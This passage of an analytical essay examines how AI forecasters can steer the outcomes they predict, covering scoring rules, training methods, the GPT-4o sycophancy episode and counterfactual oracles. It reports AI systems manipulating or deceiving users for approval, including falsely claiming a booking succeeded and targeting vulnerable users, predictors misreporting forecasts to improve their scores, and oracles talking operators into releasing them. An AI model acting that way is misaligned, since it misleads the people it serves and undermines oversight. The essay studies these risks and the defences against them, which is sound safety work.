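When several forecasts are correct, some can also score better than others. In the panic example, where 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are all correct, the Brier score rates 0.1 and 0.9 equally well and 0.5 worse. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves that for any correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1, a strictly proper rule gives a better score either to every higher correct forecast or to every lower one. If the rule treats the event and its absence symmetrically, the correct forecast furthest from 0.5 always scores best.

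Proper scoring rules can also favour a particular outcome. Suppose the designers keep the Brier score but add one point whenever a bank fails. If the forecast can't affect failures, the extra point doesn't change what the forecaster should announce, so the rule is still proper. But for the banks with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the extra point makes announcing 1 better than announcing 0. If the point is for survival instead, announcing 0 is better. The output changes with the outcome that earns the point, so a predictor that maximizes such a score is an optimizer by the relabelling test. A developer who checked only that the rule was proper wouldn't notice the problem.

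The exponential rule has the same weakness. It leads to forecasts close to correct ones, but when several forecasts would be correct, it favours the one with the highest probability. In the panic example, 90 of every 100 banks fail if the forecast is the probability that a bank will fail, and 10 fail if it is the probability that a bank will survive.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) takes the preference for predictability to an extreme. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarizes it as being about a forecasting system, apparently set up to maximize accuracy, that interferes with the world in unintended ways. Demski borrows George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever. In his story, the boot is a reliable outcome that keeps prediction error low, rather than a product of politics or spite.

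The same danger applies to forecasts about people. Hudson (2025) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that, in the worst case, the pressure towards predictability threatens human survival, because a dead human is more predictable than a live one. A proper scoring rule alone would not lead to this outcome. The predictor would also need enough influence to cause it, know that it had that influence, and choose its forecasts for their score over a long enough period.

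A less exotic case from Hudson shows that a small amount of influence can do serious harm. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be correct, because any forecast above 70% lowers the chance to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which withholds the extra care, so 90% of these patients die. Its expected Brier loss is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, whereas any forecast above 70% has a loss of more than 0.41.

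### Forecasters who can move the outcome

People forecast for money, status and prizes, so similar incentives should affect them too. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* compares a forecaster with a trader who buys contracts that each pay $1 if a candidate wins. If the trader can't affect the election, the highest price they will pay for a contract shows how likely they think a win is. But a trader who already owns many contracts may buy another at a loss if the higher price makes the candidate look stronger and improves the chance of winning, because that raises the value of the others. The price they pay then no longer shows how likely they think a win is.

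Some traders on PredictIt, an American political betting site, may have tried something similar in 2017. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* recounts from press reports that an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a poll for the Michigan Senate race, with the musician Kid Rock at 30% and the sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow, at 26%. Contracts on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing the day at 70. Kid Rock shared the poll and later said he would take a hard look at running.

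Someone who claimed to have started Delphi Analytica boasted about the publicity in a chat room for PredictIt users. A political scientist who followed the case thought that fooling the press was probably the main motive and moving the market a secondary one. In a statement, Delphi Analytica denied that its founders had created it to move markets. The case shows that an easily produced false signal can move a price and perhaps influence a candidate, but it doesn't show that anyone did it for profit.

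Forecasters can influence an answer most easily when it depends on their own forecasts. The forecasting site Metaculus has "self-resolving" questions, whose answer depends at least partly on what users predict it will be. In a comment on the same collection of examples, a reader mentions at least one instance of users manipulating such a question, but gives no details or source. Replication Markets, a contest to predict which scientific findings other researchers would be able to reproduce, provides better evidence. Replications take years, so the organizers paid some prizes early, based on an estimate calculated from the participants' own survey answers. In the eighth round, they discovered a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of the surveys. They said it would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, though fewer than they had feared.

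Someone outside a prediction market can also decide its outcome. Kalshi and Polymarket let users bet on which words a company's executives would say during an earnings call. On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended the company's call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), users had bet $84,000 on the words of that call. Fortune (2025) reprinted a social media post that mocked his decision to sway the markets.

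Armstrong settled those bets by speaking for a few seconds. The episode is weak evidence about scoring rules, because he wasn't being scored on a forecast, but it shows how asking about an event can help cause it, since he would have had no reason to read out that list without the betting. Anyone who knew of his plan could have bought a contract on an unlikely word for a few cents and collected a dollar. A trader earns most by knowing about, or causing, something the market doesn't expect, whereas a predictor with a Brier score does best when the outcome is nearly certain.

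Large markets limit how much a trader can steer the outcome through the forecast. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson model a market whose forecast is an average of its traders' predictions, weighted by their capital. A trader with little capital barely moves the average, so their score depends almost entirely on their accuracy. If every trader is small, the market's forecast is close to a fixed point. This gives no protection against someone who can change the event directly, as Armstrong did.

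States have also changed the world to make it more predictable. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* gives the example of permanent surnames, which governments introduced partly so that they could find, count, tax and conscript people. Many local people resisted. The officials wanted accuracy only as a means to get revenue and soldiers. A predictor that maximizes its score would need no aim beyond that score to make the world more predictable.

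Scoring for accuracy can also penalize a useful warning. In the summer of 2014, one forecast projected that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. That number turned out to be far too high, but the forecast became a "call to arms" that helped trigger the international response. If the forecast helped keep the epidemic smaller, a score based on the eventual number of cases would penalize the forecasters for part of their success. Because the projection assumed no further intervention, a fair score would have needed data from a world in which nobody intervened further.

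### When training rewards influence

Even if a scoring rule rewards steering the outcome, a system trained on it may not learn to steer. Modern predictors usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system's parameters to reduce its error. Whether this process rewards influencing the outcome depends on what the gradient calculation treats as fixed.

Suppose the bank agency's model announces 0.6 and 56% of the banks then fail. Ordinary gradient descent treats those failures as fixed and calculates how a slightly different announcement would have changed the loss. The average slope is 2(0.6 − 0.56) = 0.08. A higher announcement would have increased the loss, so training lowers the forecast towards 0.5. Including the depositors' reaction in the calculation would add a slope of 0.6 × (0.4² − 0.6²) = −0.12. The total would be −0.04, so training would raise the forecast towards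 1.

Treutlein and Hudson call the ordinary case a "stop-gradient" because the gradient calculation ignores how the forecast affects its own score by changing the outcome. They show that this kind of training can settle only on correct forecasts, even when the forecasts affect the data. If there are several correct forecasts, incidental factors such as the starting point determine which one it reaches. A model that learns from live outcomes may have to account for its own influence to be accurate, but ordinary gradient descent doesn't reward it for choosing an outcome that is easier to predict.

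Other training methods do give credit for a forecast's effect on the outcome. In one form of reinforcement learning, the system tries slightly different forecasts, and training makes those with better scores more likely. If the agency's model sometimes announces 0.55 and sometimes 0.65, its expected losses are 0.2495 and 0.2455. Training will favour 0.65, even though that forecast is off by 0.06 and the other by only 0.02. The method doesn't need a model of depositors, because their reaction already affects the score. Treutlein and Hudson say the same thing happens if a system learns to estimate the score of each possible forecast and announces the one with the highest estimate. It can also happen if developers compare several learning algorithms by their total loss while in use, even if each algorithm uses ordinary gradient descent.

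AI safety researchers have disagreed about whether a predictor trained only by gradient descent could learn to choose among correct forecasts. According to one argument, a strong predictor whose forecasts affect events must contain a procedure for finding fixed points, which are forecasts that remain correct after they have influenced events. Training would improve that procedure along with the rest of the model, until the procedure found the fixed points with the lowest loss.

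A critic replied with a simple procedure that finds fixed points without comparing their scores. It starts with a guess, simulates what would happen if people believed it, moves the guess 1% of the way towards the answer the simulation supports, and repeats. In the critic's example, an event never happened under one self-consistent answer and happened 90% of the time under another. The procedure started halfway between them and ended at the second, even though the event would have been perfectly predictable under the first.

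The person who originally argued that gradient descent by itself moves a model towards easier outcomes later withdrew the argument. Suppose a model predicts scenario A 70% of the time and scenario B 30% of the time, and whatever it predicts comes true. The new data will also contain A 70% of the time, so training has nothing to correct, even if B is easier to predict in detail. This example doesn't rule out a model that has learned, for some other reason, to compare possible forecasts by their expected score.

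Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence although no developer intentionally ran the gradient through it:

- The predictor may search through possible forecasts and choose one by its expected score, because its designers built it that way or because it learned to.
- Something other than gradient descent may select among predictors, such as competition between companies or population-based training, which copies the more successful models in a group.
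- A predictor trained only on historical data may generalize badly when its forecasts start to affect outcomes.
- Developers may build powerful models by a process that doesn't use gradients at all.

The risk of bad generalization is hard to test for in advance. A model could learn to report the true chance of an event, or it could learn to report whatever number has the best expected score. On questions about the past, a proper scoring rule makes the true chance the best report, so both policies give the same answers and accuracy cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ only after release, when the model's prediction can affect the outcome and the model can predict people's reactions well enough to take advantage of them.

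Hudson has also tested what happens when training does reward influence. In a toy environment, a simulated decision-maker chose among eight actions after a model had predicted the outcome of each. Hudson let the training gradient flow through the predictions' effect on the choice. The models became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, because they steered the choice towards actions with more predictable results. After an initial improvement, their accuracy across all eight actions dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving earlier, and at a lower level, than with models trained by joint scoring, in which predictors compete for accuracy.

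In that experiment, a model that predicted an action's results badly could improve its score by steering the decision-maker away from that action. This reduced the pressure on it to learn what the action would do, so the inaccuracy reinforced itself. A guardian with the same incentive to steer could talk people out of trying certain responses to a threat and remain ignorant of what those responses would do.

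The experiment shows that a trained network can learn to steer outcomes when its training rewards doing so. It doesn't show that networks learn this by any of Hudson's four routes, and Hudson calls for tests in more complex environments, especially with real data. Oesterheld and colleagues prove which forecasts would score best, but they don't study what a large model learns. None of these works documents an AI forecaster in ordinary use that misreported a probability to improve its score. To test whether any forecaster in use by late 2026 does this, researchers could vary how much its forecasts can affect the outcome and check whether its answers shift towards those that score better.

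## Selecting predictors because their outputs are useful

A predictor can end up steering outcomes even if its training never rewards steering, because people decide which predictors to keep. Developers train many versions and release one, users return to the systems whose answers they like, and buyers renew contracts when things have gone well.

Which predictors people keep depends on what they select for. Suppose a developer tests three versions of the guardian, each on 100 similar regional grids. The operators keep their reserve plants open only if the forecast chance of a blackout is above 0.5. The true chance is 0.1 with the reserves open and 0.3 with them closed.

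| Version | Forecast | Blackouts in 100 grids | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.3 | 30 | 0.21 |
| Alarming | 0.6 | 10 | 0.34 |
| Reassuring | 0.1 | 30 | 0.25 |

Suppose a developer has three versions of a model that predicts blackouts, one accurate, one that overstates the risk and one that understates it. The developer may have trained all three on prediction error alone, so that they differ only by accident. Selecting for accuracy would keep the accurate version, but selecting for good outcomes would keep the one that overstates the risk, because grids that use it have 20 fewer blackouts. If the operators resent paying for reserves and the developer keeps whichever version they rate highest, it will keep the one that understates the risk.

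Selecting for fewer blackouts leaves the operators reading a forecast of 0.6 when the true chance is never above 0.3. A developer who wanted more blackouts would drop this alarming version, so the selection process aims at an outcome even though none of the three versions does. A single round of selection among three versions only picks out a biased number. Over many rounds, with a model that can predict how its readers will react, selection might produce a general habit of choosing forecasts for their effects. Selecting for accuracy doesn't fully prevent this if the developer measures accuracy on live forecasts, since a forecast that makes the outcome easier to predict can score better than one made without regard to its effects.

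### Population-based training and hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reported the first tests of whether a learning algorithm will exploit its influence on its own data. The paper distinguishes hidden incentives from absent ones. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the score. It is hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. A change in the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the scoring method stays the same.

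In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers each round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number becomes exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting just over 0.5 is a worse prediction and adds about 0.25 to the current loss, but it lowers the next round's loss by 1. A learner that keeps doing this has a loss of about 1.25 a round instead of 2.

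Ordinary gradient descent almost never found this strategy, because it adjusts the predictions to reduce the current round's loss, which always favours zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At the end of each interval, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. They ranked the learners only by their loss in the last round of the interval. With large populations, the learners often came to predict more than 0.5. A learner that had already been doing so had an easier number to predict in the last round, so its loss was lower and it was more likely to be copied.

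The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gives 0.5 more in the current round than cooperating, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore gets −0.5 a round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The agents learned only from their current reward, so they would be expected to defect, and they did under ordinary training. With population-based training, many of them learned to cooperate, most often when the population was large and the intervals were short.

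This happened even when an interval lasted a single round, so a longer view can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picked up a correlation: an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, which raises its current reward. They checked each explanation separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer learning process that added up rewards over an interval, the agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round. An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, could learn to cooperate from the correlation alone. With no outer process and no weight on future rewards, the agent ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. The researchers had chosen a starting point that made this possible, and without it the agent always defected.

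The paper's remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If one learner makes the next round easier, a different learner benefits, so the first gains no advantage in selection. Swapping returned the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, and it stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. It worked less well with only 10 learners and selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

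Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A small neural network predicted what each user would click, and the site displayed the predicted article at the top. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in that topic, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. Population-based training, which selected for accuracy among 20 networks, produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training and changed users' interests earlier, faster and further. At the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training among networks that were more than 60% accurate, but less among weaker networks.

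Context swapping failed on the news site. The copies of the site became less alike as their users changed, so a network adapted to one copy was poorly suited to the next. A guardian's developers would have the same difficulty, since they could rotate predictors between continents only if the continents' grids stayed alike.

These environments are tiny, and the researchers built the opportunity to change the data into each of them. In the first test, the whole learner is a pair of numbers. But because it is so simple, the test shows that selecting whole learners by their results can produce steering without foresight or a goal inside the predictor.

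### Approval from users

Later work found the same kind of pressure in larger systems. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which recommender systems acquired incentives to influence their users. Its own experiments used language models, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model towards answers with a thumbs-up and away from those with a thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the new model. The training rewarded approval, with no explicit reward or penalty for manipulation.

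Within a few rounds, the model was manipulating users to get approval. In one setting, its ticket-booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to raise doubts about the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when a user wanted to hear that. The larger Gemma-2 models also behaved worse after this training.

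At first every simulated user rewarded such answers. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations vulnerable, and the model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. This policy earns the most approval, because encouraging drug use pleases the vulnerable users but would lose the approval of the other 98%. It is also hard to detect, because an inspector who reads 50 conversations at random would find only one with a vulnerable user on average. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, showed no difference between this model and the original.

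Adding ordinary safety training did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Another approach used a separate model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from falsely claiming success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to notice.

The study's main weakness is that it had no human users, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as a small share of real users would give such feedback. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found in a study with real people that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead their evaluators. Those evaluators are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. But a guardian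 that reported to a few officials for years could learn a lot about each of them.

A real product went wrong in a similar way in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

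OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes selection for users' approval at two stages of developing a model update. In training, the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and appeared to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and no test measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

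This is the company's own early account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes. It shows more clearly that, despite a warning from its experts, the company chose to release the version that users had rated well.

### What helpfulness training does to prediction

Training for approval can also distort a probability without any manipulation. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual objective for training on human feedback, which is to maximize

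E[r(x, y)] − β × KL,

where r is the reward for answering a prompt x with y, and KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* calls β the parameter that controls this movement. Nothing in the objective rewards a probability for matching how often the event happens. Its exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

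Suppose the starting model answers "yes" to the blackout question with probability 0.3 and "no" with probability 0.7. If raters give "no" a reward of 1 because it is reassuring and "yes" a reward of 0, and β is 1, the probability of "yes" falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 2.72), or about 0.14, even though the model has no new information about the grid. If the raters rewarded warnings instead, the probability would rise.

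Results from Li and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training also damages prediction, and that the damage is hard to reverse. Their tuned models predicted text worse than the base models even on conversations with AI assistants, the kind of text they were supposed to produce. Retraining both kinds of model on the test material did not close the gap. Li and colleagues think the trade-off may be fundamental, because an agent that writes a long answer has to make its own later steps predictable, while a good predictor must preserve the uncertainty in text other people write. They suggest that general systems might combine a model that predicts with a separate one that acts.

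Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments to test how well models predict people. They compared base models with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. The further training nearly always made the predictions worse. The average effect of training to follow instructions was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models' predictions kept improving.

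The cause seems to be what developers train models to do, rather than further training itself. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained further to predict people's choices in experiments. It improved by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training data.

The loss also depends on the situation. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. The base models predicted the decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In games with a single round, the tuned models were the better predictors about four times as often as the base models, and they also predicted choices between lotteries better. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning pushes predictions towards how people ought to behave.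 People behave much like that in simple games, but in longer ones they also retaliate and return favours.

A twenty-year forecast of the electricity market depends on regulators and trading firms that deal with each other repeatedly, so it looks more like predicting the longer games. Still, predicting moves in a laboratory game is very different from estimating the chance of a blackout. Tuned models are also the ones that do well in forecasting competitions, where following instructions and reasoning through evidence probably matter more than a small loss of accuracy in predicting individual choices.

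### Training forecasters on questions with known answers

Developers can avoid much of this pressure by training forecasters on events that have already happened. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way. The model read a question, gave a probability and received the negative of its Brier score as a reward. Because the events were over, the training could reward accuracy without rewarding influence.

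Resolved questions have their own drawbacks. The model may have read the answer during its earlier training, and a single outcome is a noisy guide to a probability, since an event with a true chance of 0.3 is still labeled 0 or 1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better results from training on the prices of busy prediction markets, which average many traders' opinions. But a forecaster trained this way learns to predict what traders believe, including their mistakes, and if traders read its forecasts, it can influence the prices it is trained to predict.

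Some developers also train models on questions whose answers aren't yet known. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a system called FutureWorld in which a model searches for evidence on such a question and gets its reward once the answer is known. This is as safe as training on old questions only if nobody acts on the forecasts before then.

AI forecasters have become good at questions that resolve soon. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In October 2025 the superforecasters still led, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model. From the trend, the institute projected that the models would catch up in late 2026. An AI system has also won a 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting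 tournament with human competitors.

Such results provide little evidence about twenty-year forecasts. A Metaculus Cup lasts a few months. ForecastBench began in 2024, so by October 2026 it could not have scored any forecast made more than about two years ahead. *Hindcast* (2026) tests models by replaying prediction markets, with each forecast made the day before the market closes.

A predictor can also score well on average without having any foresight. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions and includes a baseline that always predicts the event's overall frequency. If one grid in a thousand fails each week, a guardian that always answers 0.001 has an expected Brier loss of about 0.001, which looks almost perfect even though the guardian never identifies which grid is about to fail.

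### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

There is evidence that expertise can help people forecast some subjects decades ahead. In 2023, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. No AI system has a comparable record, because none existed early enough to make such forecasts.

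Developers could imitate such a record by training a model only on text from before 2006 and asking it about the next twenty years. The test would be useful, but one such period contains few independent catastrophes, so a developer who built many models and kept the one that predicted them best would mostly be selecting for luck.

Waiting a few years doesn't help much either. If the chance of a blackout within twenty years is 0.3 and the risk is spread evenly, there is a 93% chance that nothing will happen in the first four years. If the chance is only 0.02, that figure rises to 99.6%. After four quiet years, the officials who pay for the guardian would still have to decide whether to renew its contract, with almost no evidence about which forecast was right.

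They would have to rely on proxies, such as whether the reasoning sounds plausible and whether experts agree with the forecast. These may be reasonable guides at first, but selection favours predictors that score well on them. A guardian that predicted a 30% chance of disaster would have cost the operators four years of spending on reserve plants with no visible benefit, while one that predicted 2% would look sensible. The bias could also go the other way if the officials' budget depended on public alarm.

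The timing of feedback also contributed to the problem with GPT-4o. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It noticed the mistake within days because the behaviour was obvious to users. But a forecast for 2046 could please its readers for years before anyone had a reason to complain.

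Longer training horizons would not necessarily make a system safer. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding their models for feedback over conversations of up to 10 steps. The training was unstable, so these models did not become much more harmful than models trained over one or two steps, but the researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. Training a guardian on the grid's condition over several years would give developers a more meaningful signal than approval, but it would also reward the guardian for steering the grid.

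### Tools and agents

Even if developers can build an accurate predictor with no aims, buyers may prefer something that acts. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for keeping AI systems as tools. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but does nothing to make the driver follow it. He thought a far more capable AI could work the same way, reporting its calculations and leaving people to decide what to do. His tool would do more than a predictor-only guardian, because it could search for good plans as well as estimate probabilities.

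The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. An agent can act on its conclusions immediately, while a tool has to wait for a person, so a firm that uses agents will be faster and have lower costs than one that doesn't. Agents should also become more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to gather, which calculations to run and how to improve its own design can learn more than one that passively answers questions.

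Commercial development has largely gone as Gwern expected, with language models now browsing the web and running code. His economic argument is strong for power trading, where prices move in seconds. It is much weaker for signing a twenty-year contract, because the operators can take months to decide and gain nothing from an answer that arrives a second earlier. A public body also doesn't have to earn a profit from its guardian or win customers from a rival. Fybish and Susnjak note that a firm with enough influence over people's behaviour can use its predictions to steer them towards more profitable outcomes. A public forecaster has less reason to do this.

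Gwern's argument about intelligence applies to a public body as much as to a firm. A public body that kept its guardian to fixed resources and left any experiments to people would have to accept slower, somewhat less accurate forecasts. That makes sense only if the guardian can still foresee the dangers that more capable agents create.

Public ownership doesn't remove all selection pressure. A public body would probably build its guardian from a model a company had developed for paying customers, and the model might still show the effects of helpfulness training. The body would also answer to the ministers who approve its budget, and it can protect its guardian from them less easily than from the market. Ministers might replace a forecaster after a costly false alarm or reward one that supported their policies.

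## Questions and scoring rules that remove the incentive to steer

A predictor gains from steering only if its forecast can improve its score by changing what happens. Developers can try to prevent this before training by changing the question they ask or how they score the answer.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, started from a pessimistic assumption. They modelled an oracle as an agent that gets its highest possible reward by escaping its operators' control, and they assumed that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead someone to release it. Their "counterfactual oracle" removes the reward for giving that answer. Each question goes through the same procedure:

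1. The operators ask about something a computer can check later, such as whether the grid will fail this week.
2. The oracle answers. With a small probability, a random draw then hides the answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an "erasure".
3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the outcome and pays a reward according to a proper scoring rule.

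The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the outcome, S is the scoring rule and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. A message that talked the operators into releasing the oracle would earn nothing, because the reward is already zero whenever they read it. To maximize its expected reward, the oracle has to report what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. Since an unread answer can't change the outcome, the scoring rule works as intended.

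Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scheme on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the prediction, each company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If investors read it, the company made 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. If a company would make 6 with the prediction unread, the right answer under this scheme is 6, and publishing it raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The only prediction that would stay correct after publication is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones.

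The scheme requires many questions because the oracle learns only from erasures. If the draw hides one answer in 100, developers have to ask about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. Each erasure also leaves the operators without a forecast. They can't simply put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might predict this and forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. The same thing could happen if another company ran its own oracle with separate random draws, so developers would have to coordinate their erasures.

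The scheme doesn't require the oracle to be an agent. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* translates it into ordinary supervised learning, where only an automated system sees the output during training. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar scheme for human-labeled data, in which people wait until the system has handled a case before deciding whether to train on it. Either way, the argument assumes that no answer can corrupt the scoring computer, which is a physical machine. This assumption is more plausible if the answer is a single number.

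Armstrong and O'Rourke also considered restricting the oracle to a short list of answers that its operators believe to be harmless. A guardian that reports only a rounded probability is close to this design. But people still read the answers, so a forecast can still change its own outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the worst questions for such an oracle are those where naming a possibility is enough to make it likely.

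A capable model might still take its readers' reactions into account. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that training on historical data doesn't settle whether an oracle predicts the real world or a counterfactual one. A model could infer from general knowledge that forecasts can be self-fulfilling, even if it had never seen a self-fulfilling forecast in training. Random erasures reduce this risk, because a forecast that allowed for readers' reactions would be wrong whenever nobody read it. For example, the network would have lost accuracy by predicting 10.5 instead of 6. But this correction works only on the kinds of questions that have produced scored answers, which don't include twenty-year forecasts.

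Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Once someone reads it, that assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the forecast then describes a different situation from the one the reader is in.

Sometimes the operators want that answer, because it tells them what will happen if nobody is warned. But it can also mislead them badly. In the earlier example, the operators will sign the trading contract only if the forecast chance of a blackout is below 0.25. The true chance is 0.4 if they sign and 0.05 if they don't. If they would have signed without a forecast, the guardian reports 0.4 and they refuse. The forecast turns out too high, but it has led them to avoid the risk. If they would have refused without a forecast, out of caution, the guardian correctly reports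 0.05. The operators then sign because 0.05 is below their threshold, and the chance of a blackout rises to 0.4.

### Asking about each action

The operators could avoid this by asking for two forecasts, one for signing and one for refusing. The guardian would answer 0.4 and 0.05, and both numbers would still be right after the operators read them. As Hudson explains, a forecast affects the outcome through how people respond to it, so a forecast that already assumes a particular response can't affect the outcome that way.

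This works only if the operators describe their options in enough detail. "Sign the contract" doesn't specify how many reserve plants they will keep running. If a forecast of 0.4 led them to sign and keep more plants running, the forecast would again have changed the event it described.

Conditional forecasts also create a new incentive. The operators can take only one action, so they never learn whether the forecasts for the other actions were right. Suppose they must choose between two plans for repairing the grid. Plan A has a 0.6 chance of success and plan B a 0.1 chance. The operators adopt the plan with the higher forecast and score only that forecast.

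An honest predictor reports a 0.6 chance of success for plan A and 0.1 for plan B. The operators choose A, and the expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the predictor instead reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the operators choose B, which fails nine times out of ten, and the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Nobody will test the false forecast for A, because the operators don't carry out A.

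Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a single predictor advises a decision-maker who always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule ensures that the decision-maker takes the action they would most prefer. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike. Designers want such a rule because it spares them from writing down how good or bad every possible outcome would be.

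Hudson applies the result to the intensive care unit where extra care cuts a patient's chance of dying from 90% to 20%. If the hospital asks for both probabilities and the predictor answers honestly, the hospital provides the care, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The predictor does better by claiming that the care would raise the patient's chance of dying above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care, and the predictor's honest forecast of 90% without it has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

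One remedy is for the operators to choose partly at random and give more weight to the results of plans they rarely choose. If they adopt the plan with the lower forecast one time in ten, they multiply its loss by ten and the other plan's loss by 10/9. The expected loss is then the sum of the losses for A and B, whichever plan has the higher forecast. Honest reports lose 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, while reporting 0.05 for A raises the total to about 0.63. However, the operators must sometimes carry out a plan they expect to fail, which nobody would do if the plan were likely to black out a continent. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to taking very bad actions at random, and that making those actions rarer means collecting more data.

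Scoring only unread forecasts would also remove the reward for lying about A, since a hidden forecast can't affect which plan the operators choose. But the operators would then choose for their own reasons, which could distort the results. In the earlier heatwave example, blackouts happened in 5% of the weeks when operators ran the reserve plants, although running them every week would have cut the risk to 1%. A predictor scored on such weeks would learn to report 5% unless it also had the weather data.

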